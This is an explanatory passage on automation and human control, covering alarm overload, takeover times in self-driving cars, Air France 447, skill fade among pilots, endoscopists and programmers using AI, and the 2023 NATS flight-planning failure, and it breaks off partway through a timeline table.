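At Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues found that most audible alarms on a cardiac ward were heart-rate and rhythm warnings that reset themselves. They removed many of these warnings and changed others into alarms that a nurse had to attend to. In their trial, published in 2014, audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

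Useless alarms may also slow people down. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that about 99 per cent of the alarms on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond when there had been more of these alarms in the previous two hours. They may have learned to ignore the alarms, or they may have been busier in noisy periods, so the study does not prove that removing alarms would make nurses respond faster.

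Every method of reducing alarms can also hide one that someone needs. If software lists a low-flow alarm below the alarm for a stopped pump, it will be harder to notice that a pipe is also leaking. The danger is greatest when an alarm is off. In January 2010 a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died after staff had inadvertently left an alarm on his heart monitor turned off. Moving less important alarms down the list is therefore safer than deleting them, though an operator may never reach the bottom of the list during an alarm flood.

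A short trial cannot show that a quieter alarm system is safe, because emergencies are rare. If new settings on a hospital ward missed 3 per cent of emergencies, a trial covering 100 emergencies would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no misses. A plant may have only one serious upset a year, so waiting for enough of them would take decades. Engineers can instead run the new rules on recordings of past incidents and check whether each alarm that mattered would still have appeared, and how many others would have been listed above it.

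## Taking over control at short notice

Noticing the right alarm among many is only the first stage of a takeover. Suppose a car is driving itself at 70 miles an hour while its driver reads, and a chime sounds because the lane ahead is closed. The driver has to notice the chime, shift his attention to the road, work out what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then steer until the car is stable. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues describe a similar series of mental and physical stages in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. The stages can overlap, since the driver may put down his book while scanning the road. But he can't choose sensibly between braking and steering until he knows what is in front of and beside him.

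### Situation awareness

That knowledge is situation awareness, which has three levels. The driver perceives brake lights ahead, understands that traffic is merging out of a closed lane, and foresees that the lorry beside him will pull across. He needs the third level most, because at 70 miles an hour the car travels more than 30 metres each second he spends deciding.

A person who has been driving by hand already understands most of the situation. Bainbridge explained that operators in continuous control keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have made about the process, which will help with their next actions, rather than raw readings. Someone who has just looked up can read the speedometer at once but hasn't made any of those predictions.

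In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness, a person's picture of what is happening. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then the program failed. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The more control people had kept while the program was working, the less awareness they lost.

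Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Similarly, a passenger may see every turn on a journey but be unable to repeat the route because he never had to choose a turn. If they are right, better displays will help only partly, since the operator may look at all the information without using it. Their result also suggests that takeovers can go badly even when operators' skills have not had months to fade.

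### How long drivers take

Researchers have timed takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. Each time ran from the request to take over, or from the event that required it, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 85 metres in that time.

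Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the experiments set such different tasks. In one of the fastest, people braked when they saw a bright red stop sign, while in the slowest they had a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, partly because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats. An earlier review of 25 studies found that the average takeover took 1.14 seconds with three seconds' warning and 3.04 seconds with seven. Drivers may therefore take over quickly because they are in danger rather than because the system is well designed.

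Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Doing a visual task hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster |

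The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The other results come from more studies and suggest some cheap remedies. A manufacturer can show the driver's film on a fixed screen instead of a handheld tablet, and can have new owners practise a takeover before they need one. But participants usually had their second takeover soon after the first, so the one-second gain from a single practice session may not last a year.

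Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much warning is safe. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where drivers were in no physical danger, and the averages left out drivers who never responded. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers, and *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) shows how slow they can be. In a simulator, 26 people took over without time pressure, as they might when leaving a motorway, both after monitoring the car and after reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. They took longer on average, and their times varied more, after reading.

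University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the announcement of that study, urged designers to plan for the range of takeover times instead of the average. As an invented example, suppose takeovers take three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two, and follow a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve typical of response times, in which a few people are very slow. With seven seconds' warning, more than twice the average, about 45 drivers in every 1,000 would not respond in time. With ten seconds, about 11 would not. To reduce that to one driver in 10,000, the car would have to give about 24 seconds' warning.

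At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 750 metres in 24 seconds. It can give the driver that much notice of a motorway exit, which is on the map, but hardly of a tyre lying in the road. Longer-range sensors and radio messages from vehicles further ahead would help, and Zhang and colleagues recommend both over inventing new kinds of alert. When a hazard appears with less than 24 seconds' notice, the car has to brake or steer by itself.

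### Why a hand on the wheel is not control

A driver can touch the wheel within three seconds and still have little idea what is going on. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured drivers' steering and eye movements in the minute after a car's automation switched off. Experienced drivers sat in a moving simulator built round a Jaguar, which drove itself along a motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds. The analysis covered 37 people.

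For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made a burst of exaggerated corrections, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 miles an hour has gone more than a kilometre. The cars wandered least in the first ten seconds. A car on a gentle road will hold its lane briefly with almost no steering, so a straight path can be a poor sign that the driver has regained control.

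Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals. They kept their eyes on the road more steadily, whereas drivers whose glances away from the road had triggered the switch-off kept looking around for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability, but it may also have arisen because the glance-triggered system always handed over to people who were looking elsewhere. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give distracted drivers a predictable handover and attentive drivers an unexpected one.

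Drivers may need less than 40 seconds to avoid a crash, because they may be able to brake for a stopped lorry while their steering is still rough. The 40-second figure comes from one simulator and one kind of road. It is more than ten times the average that Zhang and colleagues found, mainly because it covers the last stage of the takeover, while their measurement stops at the driver's first action.

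Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little warning or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. An alert that indicated which side the hazard was on did not shorten takeover times, but it could still help a driver swerve the right way. An experiment that measures only takeover time would miss that benefit. Better measures of takeover quality include how close the car came to a collision and how hard the driver had to brake or turn.

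### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Endsley and Kiris's result implies that a designer can protect operators by automating less. The underlying idea is that the more of a task a machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse they are when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

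A 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, it ranked the designs from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two orders agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, the average agreement was +0.51, so more automation generally helped. In the nine that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, the average was −0.34, so people generally did worse if more of the task had been automated.

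Performance after a failure seemed to get sharply worse when the automation chose what to do as well as interpreting the information. A hospital computer, for example, can diagnose a patient from their symptoms and leave the doctor to choose the treatment, or it can choose the treatment as well. In the six experiments that compared these two levels of automation, the agreement was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a doctor who has to choose a treatment must think about what is wrong with the patient.

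The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. Rankings also leave out the size of an effect. If the more automated group took longer to recover, a difference of one second counts the same as a difference of one minute, provided both are statistically significant. Some of the experiments also inferred a loss of situation awareness from people's errors, so they cannot show that the loss caused the errors.

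Most participants in studies of the lumberjack effect were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, with a computer system that could guide them through the steps or perform some of the work. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or harm their performance after a failure, and it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They had argued earlier, following Perrow, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

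Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the program itself stops working or recommends the wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the computer system kept working. They argue that a program that guides a crew through a fault should help them, and that a program that does more should help more.

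They also object to how the experiment measured awareness. Operators rated which readings were important, which someone can do from general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. The crews' own ratings, however, suggested that more automation left them further out of touch with the process, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight than the performance results.

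The objection about the valve probably explains most of the disagreement. Both results could then be right, because automation can help a crew handle a fault in the plant but leave the same crew worse off when the automation itself is at fault. The awareness measure may explain some of the rest, because Tao (2021) found in another experiment on nuclear emergency procedures that more automation reduced workload but also situation awareness.

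The experiments so far can't rule out that professional skill protects people in ways that students' results don't show. In a direct test, licensed crews would use the same computer system at several degrees of automation, and experimenters would then make it skip a step or go blank. Until someone runs that test, designers can reasonably leave the choice of action to people where a machine's failure would be dangerous and people would have to take over at once. Where people have plenty of time to recover, the routine benefits of automating the choice may well matter more.

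### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Because the airspeed readings conflicted, the flight computers disconnected the autopilot, as designed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls.

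France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) gives these times, in Universal Time:

| Time | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | – | Autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:08 | 3 s | Automatic thrust control disconnects as the recorded airspeed falls from 274 knots to 156 |
| 2:10:10 | 5 s | Stall warning sounds briefly |
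| 2:10:51 | 46 s | Stall warning sounds again |
| About 2:11:40 | About 1½ min | Captain returns to the cockpit |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | Recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

One copilot took the controls almost immediately and pulled the nose up. The aircraft, which had been cruising at 35,000 feet, began to climb at more than 5,000 feet a minute and lost speed. According to BEA's *Interim Report n°3* (2011), the copilots recognised and said that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The speed reading was wrong for 29 seconds on the left-hand display and for 54 seconds on the standby instrument. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, just as the original fault was clearing, the climb had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly.

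When the stall warning sounded again, the pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, so pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft peaked at nearly 38,000 feet and began to fall. Over about a minute, the horizontal stabilizer at the tail automatically followed the pilot's commands, moving from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, and stayed there for the rest of the flight.

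The captain came back during the second minute. The copilots' problem was even harder for him, because he had not seen the climb that led to the fall. The aircraft was now dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up and its engines at high power.

The stall warning then became misleading. The aircraft's computers ignored the angle of the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. For much of the last three minutes, the warning could therefore start after the right correction and stop after the wrong one. The crew never recovered from the stall.

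A pilot had a hand on the controls within seconds, which is an excellent takeover by the measure used in most driving experiments. The automation had also failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, with an alarm and a disconnected autopilot. But an obvious failure only helps a crew notice that something is wrong. These pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected and that the speed readings were wrong, but they still did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

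AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's finding that "inappropriate control inputs" had "destabilized the flight path". The inputs have several plausible explanations. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the report, describes the crew as startled by an unfamiliar situation. Steering guidance also disappeared from the pilots' displays and reappeared, and the BEA thought this guidance might have made the pilot's actions seem right. The copilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude or practised flying by hand there, so they may have lacked skill as well as awareness. The flight recorder data cannot show how much each factor contributed. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and flown on safely, so recovery was possible, but that does not show how close those crews came to making the same mistake.

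### Matching the design to the time available

Bainbridge proposed that designers start with how fast a failure develops. She proposed automatic responses for the fastest failures and automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap, and accepted manual shutdown for processes that can safely run for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong. The five-second trading pause in the 2010 market crash worked like an automatic shutdown, because no one had to understand the crash first.

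An aircraft in flight can't stop, and its crew may have less than a minute to respond. When time is this short, Bainbridge suggested that operators "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. On flight 447, the pilots could have held the nose angle and engine power at settings known to keep an A330 flying level, without knowing their speed or the cause of the fault. The aircraft would probably have flown on much as before while the ice cleared, and the crew would have had time to go through the written procedure.

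Bainbridge thought that maintaining rehearsed responses required frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and engineers who understood the possible failures well enough to be sure that the responses covered every kind. If a failure requires more actions than a person can perform in the time, she would have the machine perform some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. The response also has to be safe even if the operator has misread the situation, since he will use it before he has had time to check. Holding a steady attitude in cruise is safe in this way for many faults, unlike a hard pull on the controls.

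Designers can often combine these methods. A car might request a takeover ten seconds before it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then stop if nobody responds. In the invented example above, 11 in every 1,000 drivers would respond too late, so a million requests would produce about 11,000 stopped cars instead of 11,000 cars with nobody in control. Stopping is safer on a hard shoulder than in a motorway lane, where the stopped car is a new hazard. Robotaxis have blocked roads by stopping when their software could not determine what to do.

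## How skills fade when machines do the work

An aircraft whose autopilot disconnects still needs someone who can fly it, whereas a car that stops when nobody takes over doesn't need a skilled driver. Automation can leave people without the ability they need in three ways. They may lose a skill, like a captain who has left most of the flying to the autopilot for years. They may never learn it, because a machine was already doing the work when they joined. Or they may be good at the work in general but know too little about a particular process. For example, they may not know why a company's payroll system pays one factory's overtime a week late.

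Each problem needs a different kind of evidence. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers should test them without the machine before and after a period of relying on it. Comparing people who have practised a lot recently with people who haven't is easier, but the two groups may differ in other ways. To show that a machine prevents learning, researchers should randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it, then test everyone without it. To find gaps in knowledge of one process, someone has to ask the staff who run it why each step exists, or what the system will do with an unusual case, because a general test of skill won't reveal those gaps.

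People's results with a machine's help do not measure their skill without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. The gap does not prove that AI harmed their learning, because the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes.

### Hand-flying and navigation

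In a 1971 experiment, newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Afterwards they could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of what to do next. Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) investigated whether airline pilots' skills fade in the same way.

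Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a simulator. The experimenters switched off different parts of the automation as the pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them didn't know. A copilot working for the experimenters carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, they flew some legs without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They left their course on one of 48 occasions and missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five of 48, compared with one of 48 when the autopilot was on. The difference in altitude misses was not statistically significant, but 16 pilots could easily be too few to detect a moderate decline. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all this automation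 off.

The pilots had more trouble without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the planned route. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead, a method they had all practised extensively in training but no longer practised.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
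| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the beacon equipment. The serious errors occurred when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

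The experimenters also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Like the crew of Air France 447, the pilots knew something was wrong but struggled to work out what to do.

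An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when they were doing it themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills by following the computer's work closely, and lose them by letting it work alone. That is plausible, but a pilot who was never good at navigation might find the computer's work harder to follow. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment shows which skills were weak, but not how much those skills had declined.

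### Recent practice and precise flying

Haslbeck and Hoermann measured hand-flying more precisely in *Flying the Needles* (2016), which compared 126 randomly selected short-haul and long-haul airline pilots. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar reanalysed the same simulator flights in *Stirring the Pot* (2018) and describe them in more detail. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots two or three. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet, so the pilots had to follow radio guidance to the runway by hand.

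The long-haul pilots flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots typically strayed from the descent path by 0.17 or 0.18 of a dot, a unit marked on the cockpit display. Long-haul pilots who kept correcting small errors typically strayed by 0.31 of a dot, and those who tended to leave them uncorrected strayed by 0.41.

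*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, two groups chosen to be as different as possible. The captains typically deviated from the descent path more than twice as far as the first officers did. The effect size was very large, at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) exceeded the one-dot limit that pilots must stay within to keep their licences.

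The captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. The study of 126 pilots included captains and first officers from both fleets, so age is a less likely explanation, but the long-haul pilots still flew the heavier type. Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, so recent practice is probably the main reason for the difference. A stronger test would be to give extra landings to randomly chosen long-haul pilots and see whether they improved.

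These results seem to conflict with Casner's finding that hand-flying skills hold up well, but his test was more lenient. He counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, and he had no comparison group of well-practised pilots. Both findings fit a skill that becomes less precise but doesn't disappear. The remaining skill may be adequate on a calm day but less adequate in gusty wind with low cloud.

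Pilots may not notice their manual flying skills fading. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They rated their own skills highly but flew below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. An airline that asks its pilots whether they need more practice may therefore get the wrong answer.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

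During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI tools can analyse the video and mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

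The 19 endoscopists were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) afterwards, when working without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

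The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Endoscopists may therefore have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each one spent looking.

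The patients also differed between the two periods. Those examined without AI had a median age of 62 in the first period and 59 in the second, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it may have missed part of this difference. However, the second group included more men, who have more adenomas than women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

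The examinations with AI do not settle whether endoscopists lost skill. In the second period, endoscopists using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI looks helpful in some trials partly because endoscopists who are used to it do worse without it. But hurried examinations or patients with fewer adenomas would also have lowered detection rates in the second period, both with and without AI.

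If AI did cause the fall, it may have done so by making the endoscopists less motivated and less focused when working without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. That would be closer to automation complacency than to a loss of skill. The endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over that long. Researchers could check by switching the tool off for several weeks, because attention might recover within days, whereas a lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild.

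Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial includes endoscopists with different levels of experience, which matters because trainees may never learn skills that experienced endoscopists already have and could lose. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that confirming the effect would take more research and that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

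### Programmers learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI stops people from learning in a randomised experiment. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant, which could write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

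The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to supervise a machine that writes it. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned much of what they knew by fixing those errors themselves.

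Screen recordings showed that people in the AI group used the assistant in six ways:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
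| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored far higher than people who used it only to get the tasks done. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups were also tiny, and the highest average came from only two people. Researchers would have to assign the approaches at random to find out whether they protect learning.

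People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing seemed to make no difference. Casner and colleagues suspect something similar about pilots who steer by hand while following the flight director, because the display still shows them how to steer. In both cases people do the physical part of the task but leave most of the mental work to a machine.

The experiment took about an hour, and participants earned a fixed fee and were told to work as fast as possible. Programmers who needed Trio for their jobs would have more reason and more chances to learn it. But Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people even less to do.

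### Knowledge of one process

None of these studies measured what people knew about a particular organisation's process. For example, a retired clerk may have been the only person who knew that a factory pays overtime late because of an old union agreement. The payroll software still applies the rule, so nobody notices that the remaining staff don't know the reason for it. When the agreement ends or the software fails, a skilled new clerk may think the delay is a mistake and correct it.

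Skills tend to fade gradually, but knowledge of why a company's rules exist can be lost on the day one person leaves. General training won't restore it, and simulator training can cover only what the simulator's designers knew. The company has to record the reasons for its rules while someone still remembers them. It could then have an employee work through a few past cases each year without the software and compare the answers with what the software did. Any difference would reveal a gap in the employee's knowledge or a fault in the software.

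### Practice as a remedy

Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create on purpose, but what people practise matters more than how long they spend in the simulator. All 57 pilots in the comparison of captains and first officers had four simulator sessions a year. The captains' last two sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. The captains' poor results are therefore a reason not to rely on simulator sessions in general, but they do not show that practising hand flying in a simulator is ineffective.

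Practice can also be too narrow. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's regular training, yet they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, so instructors could vary the faults they present. For practising navigation and diagnosis, a program on an ordinary computer may be enough, which would make frequent practice much cheaper.

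Scheduled manual work gives people practice on the real task. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when their workload is low. *Flying the Needles* also suggests having long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes to give them more landings. But according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that an imprecise approach will trigger an alert in the airline's flight-data monitoring. Airlines could respond to those alerts with more training instead of treating them as misconduct.

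An office that schedules work without AI may have trouble enforcing it. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about a quarter of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. It is also unclear how much manual work is enough to maintain skills. In the second period of the Polish study, nearly half of the examinations took place without AI, so the endoscopists had plenty of manual practice, but they still found fewer adenomas. If AI caused that decline, alternating days with and without AI did not prevent it.

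The evidence that practice on real work maintains skills is strongest for physical skills like landing an aircraft. It is weaker in medicine, where nobody yet knows whether the problem is skill or attention. For beginners learning to program with AI, the most promising rule is to have them explain or repair the code themselves before they hand it in, but that needs a proper trial too.

### What training costs, and when a skill can lapse

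If Bainbridge was right that the most reliable systems need the most training, the amount of training per failure rises steeply as systems become more reliable. Suppose a plant gives 20 operators five days of training a year, or 100 days in total. If the automation fails ten times a year, that is ten days of training per failure. If engineers improve the automation until it fails once in ten years, the same programme amounts to 1,000 days per failure, and the operators probably need more than five days each a year because they have so few real failures to learn from.

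The training is worth it if it reduces the expected harm from each failure by more than the cost of 1,000 days of training. An airline can easily justify that, since one failure may kill hundreds of people. If a failure would only delay a company's automated invoices by two days, the training probably isn't justified, and the company would do better to accept the delay.

Some skills can lapse safely. Few people need to be able to do long division quickly, because calculators are cheap and a spare is always nearby. Skills replaced by an automated process can also lapse safely if the process can stop without serious harm or an independent backup can take over. If people will eventually have to do the work themselves, they must also be able to relearn it, or hire someone who knows how, before the delay becomes harmful.

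The hardest condition to meet for safely letting a skill fade is that nobody needs it for anything else, especially for checking the machine. The pilots in Casner's study could perhaps safely forget how to tune a radio beacon if their aircraft had enough independent ways to navigate. But most of their errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next, and pilots need to keep track of both to notice when the flight management computer is following the wrong route. A hospital can often postpone a colonoscopy if its AI tool breaks down, but when the tool works, the endoscopist still has to spot the adenomas it misses.

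## Restarting and replacing an automated process by hand

When a process that cannot be paused, such as air traffic control, loses its automation, some people have to repair it while others do its work by hand. Repair usually takes a few people who know the system very well, while manual work takes many people with ordinary training and often separate equipment. A bank may have an engineer who can restart its payment software in an hour, but not enough staff to send by hand the 50,000 payments due in that hour.

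To restart an automated process or do its work by hand, people need access to the machines, and that access may depend on the network or login system that has failed. They also need to see what state the process is in, including any half-finished work. Someone needs the authority to change a live system, call in outside help or reduce the service. Someone also has to know how the systems connect, because the fault may lie between two machines that are both working as designed. There must also be enough people to do the work. The UK's air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 exposed weaknesses in all of these areas.

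### The flight plan that stopped both computers

The air traffic company NATS receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. A NATS program finds the UK part of each route and passes it on for controllers to use. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority appointed, traces the failure to one plan. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, arrived at 8:32 AM on a public holiday.

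A flight plan lists waypoints, or named points along the route, and Eurocontrol adds more to the airline's list. The program found where this flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for an exit point that was also in the airline's original list. It correctly rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The airline's list included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass about six hours before reaching the UK.

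The program therefore calculated that the flight would leave the UK before entering it. It shut itself down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan had first arrived. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against many hardware faults, but it ran the same software.

NATS had used the program since 2018 to process more than 15 million plans without this problem. In June 2024 a NATS engineer gave the original 2018 software the same plan in a simulator, and it set the plan aside for manual handling and carried on. According to an addendum to the review, that version had a check for nonsensical results, which NATS had never known about. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left the check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, so the plans processed before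 the rewrite are little evidence of how safe the later version was. Testers ran more than 400,000 plans through the new version, but none had the same rare combination of waypoints.

Both versions also lacked a rule from NATS's design document because the manufacturer had missed it when writing the code. The rule would have stopped the program from looking for an exit point earlier in the route than the entry point.

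### Why restarting failed

Flight plans reach the program through a message switch, which keeps each message in a queue until the program acknowledges it. The program shut down before acknowledging the faulty plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers reconnected the program, the switch sent the plan again and the program shut down again.

The operator of the switch had followed standard procedure and set up a second queue to hold messages back, but the queue caught only new messages. According to NATS's own investigation, staff thought the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan and searched for a more complicated fault inside the program. The program's log recorded an error without recording which plan was involved.

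NATS has four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers are always on site, and each covers 50 to 60 systems. Level 2 engineers know about five systems each and are on call from home on public holidays. Level 3 engineers are design experts who work office hours and may not change live systems themselves. Level 4 is the manufacturer. Staff went up the levels in order:

| Time | Since the failure | Event |
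|---|---|---|
| 8:32 AM | – | Main program and backup shut down |
| 8:59 AM | 27 min | Level 1 engineer tries restarting the software |
| 9:06 AM | 34 min | Staff first contact the Level 2 engineer, who helps remotely |
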